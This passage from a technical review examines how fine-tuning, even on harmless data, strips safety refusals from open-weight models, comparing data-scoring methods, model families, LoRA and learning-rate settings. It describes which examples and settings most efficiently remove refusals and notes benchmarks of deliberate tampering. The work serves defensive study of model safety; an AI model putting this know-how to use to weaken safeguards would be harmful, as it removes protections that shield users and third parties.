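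The derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, but in practice fine-tuning comes last and usually includes none of the older data. A formula based only on dataset sizes also can't explain why Llama 3 8B complied with between 19.6% and 52.1% of harmful requests after training on the same three tasks in different orders.

Fine-tuning also does more than return a model to its pretrained state. In tests by Qi, Panda and colleagues, pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but the aligned version reached 87.9% after six steps on harmful data. If fine-tuning had only reversed alignment, the rate would have stopped near 68.6%. The fine-tuned model had lost its refusals but kept the ability to follow instructions, which alignment training had also taught it. Dataset size may help to explain why alignment is fragile in general, but it doesn't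 explain why refusals are lost first.

### Finding risky examples before training

Someone with a dataset of customer questions can't use any of these explanations to determine whether fine-tuning on it is safe. Moderation tools don't help much either, because they detect harmful content and the dataset may contain none. Researchers have therefore tried to score individual examples by their likely effect on the model.

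*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) scores harmless examples by how closely the model activations or gradients they produce match those of known harmful examples. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for outliers, harmless examples that would change the model unusually strongly. This method needs no harmful examples for comparison.

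Guan and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, using examples from Alpaca and Dolly. After training on 100 high-scoring examples, the model's replies to harmful requests had an average harm rating of 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5, about the same as after 100 openly harmful examples. After 100 random examples, the rating stayed near its starting value of 1.2. A few unusual examples in a dataset can therefore do much more damage than its average examples.

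Harm peaked when Guan and colleagues fine-tuned on about 50 to 100 outliers, then fell as they added lower-ranked examples, perhaps because these diluted the effect of the others. The highest-scoring examples therefore deserve attention in data screening even when the dataset as a whole looks ordinary. The unadjusted outlier score favoured very short answers, so it partly measured length.

A low score does not guarantee safety. Guo and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that each method ranked as least risky. The table compares the resulting harmful compliance rates with those after training on 100 random examples.

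| Starting model | Random examples | Least similar to harmful data | Least outlying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing examples with low similarity to harmful data reduced the damage in all three versions, but each still complied with more than half of the requests. Choosing by outlier score helped less, and in one case the examples the score ranked as safest did more damage than random ones. The harsh training probably contributed to the damage too, since 100 random Alpaca examples did no measurable harm to Llama 2 in Guan and colleagues' experiment.

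### Scoring a whole dataset

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, set out to rank every example in a dataset, not just the extremes. They first fine-tuned copies of a model on harmful data and on safety preferences to learn which way the weights moved in each case. They then estimated how each benign example would move the weights. An example gets a high risk score if its update points more towards the harmful copy than the safe one.

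Training three models on Dolly and Alpaca moved their weights steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safe one. Safety didn't always decline at the same rate as the weights moved. For Qwen3 8B on Dolly, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest, then dropped below 1 as they slowed. A model that passes a safety test early in training could therefore be close to a sudden loss of safety.

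To compare methods of scoring risk, Wang and colleagues formed five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest to lowest predicted risk, and trained a separate model on each group. The methods included a reward model that rates how safe each example is, and LARF, which compares activations at layers that are sensitive to safety. Each cell below gives two harmful compliance rates, as percentages, the first for the model trained on the highest-risk group and the second for the model trained on the lowest-risk group. A useful score should give a high first rate and a low second one.

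| Score | Qwen3 8B, Dolly | Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | Llama 2 7B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, activations | 10 / 26 | 9 / 3 | 46 / 23 | 20 / 42 | 13 / 11 | 11 / 1 |
| Similarity, gradients | 3 / 16 | 2 / 6 | 57 / 17 | 33 / 27 | 22 / 12 | 5 / 6 |
| Outliers | 48 / 21 | 3 / 26 | 23 / 28 | 77 / 39 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 5 |
| LARF | 84 / 1 | 14 / 2 | 61 / 11 | 65 / 5 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
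| Reward model | 60 / 5 | 51 / 7 | 68 / 20 | 70 / 16 | 44 / 0 | 19 / 0 |
| Weight movement (BeaverTails) | 71 / 3 | 51 / 3 | 80 / 5 | 66 / 0 | 45 / 0 | 30 / 0 |

The similarity and outlier scores often ranked the groups the wrong way round. Some of those gaps are within the nine points that changing the random seed can produce, but others are too large to dismiss. The test is also somewhat unsuited to the outlier score, which Guan and colleagues designed to find about 100 influential examples, not to rank 5,000. That may be why the score worked so much better in their experiment on Llama 2 than it did here.

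Wang and colleagues' own score ranked the highest- and lowest-risk groups correctly in all six columns. It did so both in the version shown in the last row, which takes its harmful data from the public safety dataset BeaverTails, and in a second version that uses different data. The gap between the two groups averaged 49.9 points across both versions. The much simpler reward model averaged 43.8, though it was less reliable for the groups in between. Many teams may do better to start with the reward model, because it doesn't require them to train a harmful copy of their model.

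Because the reward model detects unsafe content and succeeded in finding the risky examples, some of the damage may come from mildly unsafe material in the supposedly benign Alpaca and Dolly datasets.

Scores calculated on one model can help rank data for another, but less reliably. Scores from Qwen3 8B correctly ranked the groups for the 32-billion-parameter version, where compliance ranged from 28.9% for the riskiest group to 2.0% for the safest. They also ranked the groups correctly for Llama 3.1 8B, but even the safest group led to 28.0% compliance there, so a low rank doesn't show that data is safe. The results also depend on which version of a model is used to calculate the scores. When Wang and colleagues used a less suitable version of Qwen, compliance after fine-tuning on the group ranked riskiest fell from 71% to 38%, so the scores were missing many of the most damaging examples.

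The kind of similarity that best predicts the loss of refusals may depend on the model. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on a quarter of a speech dataset, chosen for its similarity in meaning to harmful requests, and compliance rose to 87.1%, compared with 5.4% for a random quarter. For Qwen2.5-Omni, data chosen for similarity in sound did more damage than data chosen for similarity in meaning. A team using a similarity score should therefore test it on its own model before relying on it.

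### Overlap with the original safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose comparing the new fine-tuning data with the data that originally taught the model to refuse. They suspected that safety data resembling the later task would make refusals less durable. To test this, they aligned pretrained Llama 2 7B and 13B models themselves, training some versions on the safety examples most similar to a later task and others on the least similar.

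The versions with similar safety data usually ended up less safe. The largest gap was 10.33 points, for the 13-billion-parameter model after training on dialogue summaries, when the two versions gave harmful replies to 80.3% and 70.0% of requests. But similar versions already differed by about six points on average before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably added only about four.

The 7-billion-parameter models give a cleaner comparison because they started out almost equal. After benign training, the gaps between them were 3 to 7 points, small enough that differences between training runs could matter. The pattern also had exceptions. Safety examples chosen at random sometimes did worse than the most similar ones, and in one test with openly harmful training data the order reversed.

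The amount of safety data made a bigger difference than overlap did. After training on Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies to 32.3% of requests if it had learned from the full set of about 7,700 safety examples, and to 45.3% to 56.3% if it had learned from 1,000. Most people can't calculate overlap because few developers publish their safety data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning providers could use overlap to choose among several aligned models for a customer's task.

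A simpler check is to give the training requests to the starting model and see which ones it refuses. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that harmless examples can weaken refusals of harmful requests when they train a model to answer requests it would previously have refused. Some kinds of these examples did little damage, so their number is not a reliable measure of risk, but a dataset with many of them is worth inspecting even if every request and answer in it is harmless.

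## Choosing the starting model

No model family has proved reliably better than the others at keeping its refusals. When researchers search for the most damaging fine-tuning, models of similar size end up about equally harmful. Fine-tuning on benign data produces larger differences, but the ranking of the families changes from study to study. A model's harmful compliance rate before fine-tuning is easier to establish than how well its family keeps refusals, and it often matters as much as the increase that fine-tuning causes.

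### TamperBench

The broadest comparison is TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in 2026 and which covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen are ordinary releases: Llama 3 in three sizes, Qwen3 in four and Mistral 7B, each in a pretrained and a post-trained version. (Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining, including instruction tuning and safety training.) The other five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that researchers had hardened against tampering.

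Hossain and colleagues modified each model in nine ways. Two represent accidents and train the model on passages from books, one with full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. Six use harmful data in English, translated into French, or combined with a jailbreak. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 combinations of training settings for each pairing of a model with a kind of fine-tuning. They then reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the versions that lost no more than 10% of their MMLU-Pro accuracy. The ninth modification required too much compute for this search, which may be one reason it had comparatively little effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

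Without that cap, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3 8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. The cap is only approximate because the test used 560 questions. With that many questions, a score of 45% has a margin of error of about four points, nearly as large as the 4.5-point drop the cap allows from that score. Some versions near the limit may therefore be included or excluded by chance.

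All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and their averages over the malicious modifications were between 0.82 and 0.85. Benign fine-tuning did far less damage. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two benign modifications, even though the search had picked the most harmful settings there too.

### Why a worst-case search hides differences

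Suppose that a fraction q of all training settings would break a model's refusals. If a search tries 40 settings at random, the chance that it finds at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰

This is practically 100% for a model that breaks under half of all settings, and still 98.5% for one that breaks under only a tenth of them. The two models would get almost the same worst-case result, although a person who fine-tuned each once would be five times as likely to break the first. TamperBench's search probably hides even more of the difference, because it uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Scores also can't exceed 1, so models that all end up near 0.9 can differ only slightly.

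TamperBench is therefore more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights than to a company planning one round of fine-tuning on its own customer data.

### Pretrained and post-trained versions

The pretrained and post-trained versions of a model differed in how harmful they were after harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had not wiped out everything that post-training had added. Which version was more harmful depended on the model family. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores after the malicious modifications, assigned by a small judge model that Hossain and colleagues could run themselves.

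| Model | Pretrained version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Their main judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave higher scores but showed the same pattern. It scored Qwen3 4B at 0.76 with post-training and 0.84 without. The agreement between the judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because the small judge was trained on the same kind of scores. The gaps of 0.03 or 0.04 are also small enough to be due to chance.

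GPT-4o-mini's ratings show where the gap for Qwen3 4B comes from. The post-trained version refused 15% of requests and the pretrained one 9%. Averaging their ratings for specific and convincing content, and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1, gives 0.889 and 0.926. The overall scores are then

post-trained: (1 − 0.15) × 0.889 = 0.76

pretrained: (1 − 0.09) × 0.926 = 0.84

Extra refusals account for about 60% of the gap, and poorer answers account for the rest. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions of Qwen3 refused almost equally often, 11% and 10%, so most of the small gap at that size comes from the quality of the answers.

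Llama's reversal doesn't mean that its pretrained models are safer. At 8 billion parameters, both versions refused 10% of requests after tampering, and the post-trained one just wrote slightly better answers. At 1 billion, the pretrained version seemed to refuse more, 20% against 12%, but the judge may have counted some non-answers as refusals. Hossain and colleagues read ten of the pretrained model's replies before and after LoRA fine-tuning. Before, nine merely continued the user's text. Afterwards, two still did, and none of the ten was a refusal.

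Comparing released models can't show which part of post-training makes refusals last, because developers differ in their data, their methods and the order of their training stages. Experiments that vary the safety training of one model are more informative, but their results conflict. Hsiung and colleagues found that extra safety examples left Llama 2 safer after it was trained on Alpaca, but in Guo and colleagues' harsher experiment, Llama 3.1 8B still lost most of its refusals.

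### What a low final score can mean

A fine-tuned model can have a low harmfulness score because its score was low before training or because the training changed it little, and either is a reason to choose it. The score can also be low because the model's answers are poor, which is not a reason to choose it.

Mistral 7B Instruct had a StrongREJECT score of 0.64 before Hossain and colleagues modified it, and 0.90 in the worst case. Because the maximum score is 1, its score could rise by at most 0.36, so ranking models by how much their scores rose would make it look safer than it is.

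The same problem affects compliance rates. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment with three benign tasks, Mistral 7B went from 52.1% to an average of 68.7%, and Llama 3 8B from 5.8% to 33.6%. Mistral's rise was smaller, but it had fewer refusals to lose. A fairer measure of durability is

share of refusals lost = (rate after − rate before) / (100 − rate before)

By this measure, Mistral lost about 35% of its refusals and Llama about 30%. Llama also finished with half of Mistral's compliance rate, which matters more to anyone deploying either model.

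Poor answers explain most of the apparent resistance of very small models. After malicious tampering, the pretrained Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.76 and the pretrained Qwen3 8B scored 0.84, but they refused nearly the same share of requests, 12% and 10%. If the small model had answered as well as the large one, it would have scored about

(1 − 0.12) × 0.84 / (1 − 0.10) = 0.82

About three-quarters of the gap is therefore a difference in ability.

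A starting model can also look safe because its answers are poor. The pretrained Mistral 7B scored 0.31 before tampering, less than half the post-trained version's score, but Hossain and colleagues read ten of its replies and found four incoherent. Of the ten they read from the original post-trained Qwen3 4B, five were incoherent and five were refusals. Ten replies are too few to estimate a rate, but they show why a tester should read some replies before treating a low starting score as evidence of safety.

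### Families under benign data

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on ordinary conversations, using LoRA and three other methods that train few parameters. They analysed 235 fine-tuned versions, leaving out those that had crashed or could no longer hold a conversation. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B replied safely to 93.9% of 330 harmful requests, Gemma 7B to 92.1%, Qwen2.5 7B to 83.9% and Mistral 7B to 55.2%.

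Across all versions, safety fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Gemma was the only family with a significant decline, while Qwen improved slightly on average. Mistral varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points.

That result for Gemma should be treated with some caution. For technical reasons, Taraghi and colleagues could not include Gemma in their preference-training runs, so its average comes from a different mix of runs. Preference training also gave steadier results than supervised fine-tuning. Their judge was Llama Guard 2, which agreed poorly with human labels in Xie and colleagues' comparison. In an experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues, training on dialogue summaries hardly affected Gemma but badly weakened Llama 2.

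Developers' published descriptions of their safety training only partly predicted these models' starting scores. According to its documentation, Mistral has no moderation mechanism, which fits its low score. Gemma's developers describe no dedicated safety tuning and Llama's describe two stages of it, yet the two models started with almost the same score.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared eight fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and four of Qwen3 1.7B, all published by other people, with the original aligned models. On tests of harmful requests, the Llama group was 4.9 points less safe on average and the Qwen group 0.7 points safer.

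Neither average describes its family well. The Llama group includes the pretrained model, which is not a fine-tune of the aligned one. The average loss is 3.1 points without it, and 1.3 after also leaving out a model that lost 14.2 points. The Qwen group ranges from a coding model that lost 13.5 points to a function-calling model that gained 18.5. All four Qwen models did worse on tests of needless refusal, by 20.1 points on average and by 29.7 for the function-calling model, so some of Qwen's apparent safety is a greater tendency to refuse any request, harmful or not.

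The table lists these two studies with three others that also compared model families under a shared fine-tuning recipe. Losses are in percentage points of refusal, compliance or safety, depending on the study, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Training data | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth and colleagues | Mathematics, code and Dolly, separately | Qwen3 4B, 12 on average | Llama 3.2 3B, 38 on average |
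| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Three tasks in sequence | Gemma 2 9B, 4 to 13 | Llama 3 8B, 14 to 46 |
| Bach and colleagues | Dolly | Llama 2 7B, 21 | Qwen 2.5 7B, 25 |
| Taraghi and colleagues | Conversations | Qwen2.5 7B, slight gain | Gemma 7B, significant loss |
| Han and Takahashi | Published models of many kinds | Qwen3 1.7B, gain of 0.7 | Llama 3.2 1B, 4.9 |

Qwen models lost the least in three of the five studies and Llama models lost the most in three, but this pattern is only suggestive. The four-point gap in Bach and colleagues' row is smaller than the nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues found between random seeds. Different generations of Gemma appear at opposite ends of the table.

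When Qwen models lost less of their refusal behavior, they also tended to have refused less before training. In Seth and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 4B refused 65.5% of harmful requests before training and Llama 3.1 8B refused 80.3%. After training on Dolly, Llama's rate had fallen further but was still higher, at 40.4% against Qwen's 34.4%. After training on code, Qwen refused more, at 65.2% against Llama's 51.1%. The better choice therefore depended on the training data, and a developer could not have identified it from the starting rates or the model families.

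A team with two or three candidate models should therefore fine-tune each on a sample of its own data, preferably with more than one seed, and compare the final rates. The sample should not be too small, because a short pilot may exaggerate how much the choice of model will matter in the full run. In *Objective Matters*, jailbreak resistance results grouped by model family after 25,000 tokens of training, but by 400,000 tokens they had begun to group by training objective instead.

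A candidate model's training history is also worth checking, because some available models have already been specialised for a field. *SafeCOMM* (2025) tested models for the telecommunications industry. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless telecom data raised Llama 2's rate of harmful replies from 5.0% to 36.7% on one test. Two models that had gone through continued pretraining (further next-token training) on telecom text, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, gave harmful replies in more than 70% of cases on the same test. Such a model may know the field well, but it has few refusals left to preserve.

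### Does size help?

The evidence leans slightly towards larger models ending up more harmful than smaller ones after fine-tuning on harmful data. This happened in Bowen and colleagues' experiments and in two of TamperBench's three comparisons with larger models. In the third, which combined harmful data with a jailbreak, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.89. Canale's October 2026 review of scaling trends lists four other studies that found refusals fragile but reported no trend with size. It lists none that found larger models safer.

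Canale also found no paper that directly measures how the effort needed to hold a model to a fixed safety target changes as the model grows. Most of the closest studies compare only two to five sizes or mix different model families, many stop at 70 billion parameters, and they define safety in different ways. For fine-tuning, the corresponding experiment would be to count how many examples it takes to push each size of one family past the same compliance rate. Researchers have mostly given each model the same amount of fine-tuning and compared final scores.

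With benign data, however, the few available comparisons suggest that smaller models are more vulnerable. Llama 3.2 3B lost more on average than Llama 3.1 8B in Seth and colleagues' experiment, and Llama 3.2 1B was the only model that became more harmful on average in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment. But the small Llama models come from a later release than Llama 3.1 8B, so differences in training may explain these results just as well as size.

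Size has a clearer effect on what a model can do once its refusals are gone. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* covers Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The paper multiplies each model's accuracy on questions about hazardous chemistry by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. With the safeguards removed, this product grew with model size. The paper's fine-tuning software had been tested only up to 70 billion parameters, so the result for the largest model probably comes from its other method, which suppresses refusals without training. A small model that is good enough for the task therefore limits the harm if fine-tuning goes wrong, even if it is no better at keeping its refusals.

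### Newer models

Most of this evidence concerns Llama 2 and 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and results for one generation of a family may not carry over to the next. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used automated searches for prompts that would draw harmful replies from four generations of Gemma, none of them fine-tuned. The success rates were 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

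Gemma 3 was thus a weaker starting point than the model it replaced, at least against this kind of attack. Much of the change may come from a few topics, since the rate for misinformation rose from 16.7% to 79.6%. The four models ranged from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so the study can't separate the effects of generation and size. Gemma 4's better starting point also doesn't show that it would keep its refusals through fine-tuning.

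Fine-tuning results are scarce for these newer families. Seth and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, whose refusals weakened after fine-tuning on code and on Dolly but not on mathematics. A smaller part of Han and Takahashi's audit covered five Qwen3.5 27B models, too few to characterise the family. No one seems to have published measurements of how benign fine-tuning affects refusals in Gemma 4 or Kimi K2.

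*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before release to find out how much harm a malicious user could do with it. This test doesn't show how well the model's refusals would survive ordinary training compared with those of Llama or Qwen.

Kimi K2 and gpt-oss are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. In principle, fine-tuning could weaken refusals in such a model by changing the experts or by changing which of them handle a harmful request. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) proposes a defence against the second kind of change. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that harmful fine-tuning also removed the refusals of DeepSeek-R1, another mixture-of-experts model. *Not All Refusals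 Are Equal* (2026) edited the weights of 24 models directly instead of fine-tuning them. It found that mixture-of-experts models were more resistant on average and that resistance had no steady relationship with size. It is unknown whether they would also be more resistant to fine-tuning, because nobody appears to have trained comparable models of both types on the same benign data.

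## Choosing the training method and its settings

Once the data and the starting model are fixed, the learning rate is the setting that most clearly affects how often the model still refuses after fine-tuning. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning seems to make little difference. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (RLVR) has done little damage to refusals in the few models tested, but none of those tests included a fair comparison with supervised fine-tuning.

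### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues repeated three of their experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat using LoRA, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning, which all freeze the original weights. The table shows the harmful compliance rate, as a percentage, after two of these experiments. In both, the rate was 0.3% before fine-tuning.

| Method | 100 harmful examples | One epoch of Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
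| Full fine-tuning | 80.0 | 16.1 |
| LoRA | 80.6 | 25.2 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 42.4 | 24.8 |

For the harmful data, they searched for the most damaging settings of each of the three lighter methods. The results for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by two requests out of 330.

With the recommended settings for each method, LoRA's rate on Alpaca was nine points higher than full fine-tuning's. But the LoRA run used batches of 16 examples and the full run batches of 128, so LoRA took about eight times as many steps. In a separate experiment, full fine-tuning with batches of 16 gave a rate of 23.6%, which was 1.6 points, or about five requests, below LoRA's. The average harm rating was 2.18 out of 5 in both runs. LoRA's learning rate was still five times as high, but that is only about half the ratio Thinking Machines found best. Relative to that ratio, LoRA was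 trained more gently and still lost as many refusals.

TamperBench reports the same result for harmful data on a larger scale. The average worst-case StrongREJECT score across its 21 models was 0.82 after full fine-tuning and 0.81 after LoRA. Hossain and colleagues searched the same range of learning rates for both methods, so a poorly chosen rate probably didn't put either one at a disadvantage. However, a worst-case search can hide differences between methods, just as it does between models. Both methods also raised harmfulness, with little loss of ability, in the two benign conditions, where the training data were passages from books. Those conditions would be more useful to an ordinary fine-tuner.

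None of these comparisons checked that the two methods had learned the task equally well. A fair test would train with each method at several learning rates, pick the versions that reach the same task accuracy, and compare their refusals. Without one, cost is a good reason to choose ordinary LoRA but safety is not. (Researchers have also designed LoRA variants specifically to protect refusals.)

### Why a small update can still remove refusals

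LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, so it's natural to expect it to disturb the model less. But the rank limits how many directions an update can use, not how far it can move the model along them. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input x the output of the matrix changes by

BAx = b × (a · x)

A rank-1 update can change a weight matrix's output along only one direction, but the rank doesn't limit the size of that change. If refusals depend heavily on one direction in the activations, as Arditi and colleagues found, a rank-1 update can damage them.

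In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that rank 1 is also enough to teach refusals. They trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and coding. LoRA made them about as safe and left most of their reasoning ability intact. When they varied the rank for the largest model, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning ability. Full fine-tuning on the same data changed most layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, far more than seems necessary to teach refusals.

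This may look like evidence that LoRA preserves whatever a model already knows. Xue and Mirzasoleiman warn against applying their result to task training on an aligned model, and their theory suggests why. In a simplified linear model, they find that

damage to the old ability ∝ (rank beyond what the new task needs) / (dimension of the old ability)

Reasoning depends on many independent directions, so a little excess rank hardly hurts it. If refusal depends on only a few, the same excess rank would do much more damage. An ability that depends on 100 directions would be damaged a hundredth as much as one that depends on a single direction. This analysis uses a linear model and may not hold for real language models, but it gives no reason to expect LoRA to preserve refusals.

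The choice of layers also mattered. Training only 16 middle layers was often enough to teach refusals, while training only early or late layers worked less well. The best single target was the up-projection, a matrix in each layer that expands a token's activations before further processing. It would therefore be reasonable to test whether keeping task training out of the middle layers protects existing refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman were adding refusals and didn't test this.

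Scaling can also confound comparisons between ranks. Software usually multiplies BA by α/r, where α is another setting. Raising r while keeping α fixed shrinks that factor, so two runs can differ in the size of their updates as well as in rank. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by always setting α to twice the rank.

### Learning rate and batch size

Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca for one epoch with each of eight combinations of learning rate and batch size. The table shows the resulting harmful compliance rates as percentages.

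| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.00005 | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 roughly doubled the compliance rate at every batch size. The increases were 16 to 23 percentage points, well above the nine points that Fraser and colleagues saw between random seeds. Batch size had a weaker effect, with a reduction from 128 to 16 adding 7.5 points at the lower learning rate and 12.2 at the higher one. Each compliance rate comes from a single run, so chance could account for much of the batch size effect.

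The learning rate also seems to matter beyond its effect on how far training can move the weights. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples in this version, so an epoch takes about 3,130 steps in batches of 16 and 390 in batches of 128. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives

lower rate, batches of 16: 3,130 × 0.00002 = 0.063

higher rate, batches of 128: 390 × 0.00005 = 0.020

The second run had less than a third of the potential movement, yet the model complied with 34.2% of harmful requests after it, compared with 23.6% after the first. A few large steps may do more harm than many small ones, but the gap is only slightly larger than the spread between seeds, so the comparison needs repeating.

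A lower learning rate could also preserve refusals because the model learns less of the task. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tried to rule this out by training for more epochs when the settings slowed learning and by measuring usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored from 1 to 10. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches before each step and so has nearly the same effect as a larger batch. For Llama 2 7B Chat trained on Dolly, better settings cut the harmful compliance rate from 15.96% to 4.62% with similar MT-Bench scores. They conclude that poor settings, rather than an unavoidable trade-off, cause much of the damage attributed to benign data.

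I would expect the direction of this result to hold, but three details make it less reassuring than it looks.

The first is that Kim and colleagues counted refusals by keyword matching, and their percentages are consistent with a test of 520 requests, the size of AdvBench. Qi and colleagues had found that Llama 2, fine-tuned on Alpaca at the officially recommended settings, complied with only 5.2% of AdvBench requests when judged by keyword matching. The same model complied with 16.1% of their own, broader set of requests. A model that scores below 5% on the easier test may therefore still have lost a substantial share of its refusals on other requests.

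MT-Bench is also a poor check on whether the model learned its task. Llama 2 7B Chat scores 6.27 on the official leaderboard, but Kim and colleagues' version scored 3.88 after fine-tuning on Dolly. Even allowing for differences in scoring, the training seems to have made the model worse at general conversation, so a run in which it learned less could easily have scored as well or better.

Changing the data helped more than changing the settings. After training on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, the model complied with none of the harmful requests and scored 4.83 on MT-Bench. With 50,000 examples, it complied with one request (0.19%).

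A fine-tuner should still start with a low learning rate and raise it only if the model fails to learn the task. This is easy to try, and both studies found that higher rates did more damage.

### Epochs

Training for longer doesn't have a consistent effect. After one, three and five epochs on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 31.8%, 27.3% and 23.0% of Qi and colleagues' harmful requests, and Llama 2 with 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. If overfitting had made the answers worse, as Qi and colleagues suggest, some fully harmful replies should have turned into weaker ones with middling harm ratings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, the average rating of the replies that scored below 5 fell from about 1.3 after one epoch to 1.1 after five:

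(2.03 − 0.230 × 5) / 0.770 = 1.14

A rating of 1 means a refusal or a safe redirection, so a partial return of refusals explains these figures better than a drop in the quality of harmful answers. The judge may have given some useless answers a 1, which would weaken this explanation.

Kim and colleagues found that the effect of extra epochs depends on the learning rate. At 0.00005, compliance with harmful requests stayed high however long they trained. At 0.00002, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% as training continued, while MT-Bench scores held steady or improved. But Fraser and colleagues' five-epoch runs showed that a low rate doesn't guarantee that refusals will recover. A practical approach is to save the model after every epoch, test each version on both the task and harmful requests, and keep the one with the best balance.

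### What the RLVR bound proves

In RLVR, the model learns from answers it writes itself, not from ones that someone else chose, and each answer earns a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that this difference protects refusals. They analyse training that maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

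where β sets how heavily training penalises drift from the starting model's answers.

Their proof assumes that every answer follows one of a limited number of paths, or patterns of response, such as refusing or solving a problem step by step. Path r leads to a correct answer with a fixed probability g(r) and to a safe one with a fixed probability s(r). Training changes only how often the model takes each path. The best possible tuned model then takes path r with probability

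p*(r) = p(r) × w(r) / E[w], where w(r) = exp(g(r) / β)

Here p(r) is the starting probability, and E is an average over the starting model's paths. Training makes successful paths more common, and a smaller β strengthens the effect. The average safety of the tuned model is E[s × w] / E[w]. Since E[s × w] equals E[s] × E[w] plus the covariance of s and w,

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

The proof by Cho and colleagues shows that the change in safety is equal in size to the right-hand side, which they present only as an upper limit. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

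The same formula works for any property of a path, including whether it is a refusal. Suppose the training set contains a harmless chemistry question that the starting model refuses 20% of the time and otherwise answers correctly. Refusing earns 0 and answering earns 1. With β = 1, the share of refusals falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2.72) = 8%

With β = 0.1, refusals almost disappear. A reward unrelated to safety can therefore train a model not to refuse, so it is worth checking which training questions the starting model refuses.

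The theorem's main weakness is that it treats each prompt separately, as if a model could change its answers to mathematics problems without changing anything else. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, which is how training on benign data can erode refusals. By the theorem's logic, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics wouldn't affect refusals either, because its loss contains no harmful requests. The theorem therefore can't explain why RLVR would be safer.

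Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit for when success and safety are not independent:

change in safety ≤ √χ²

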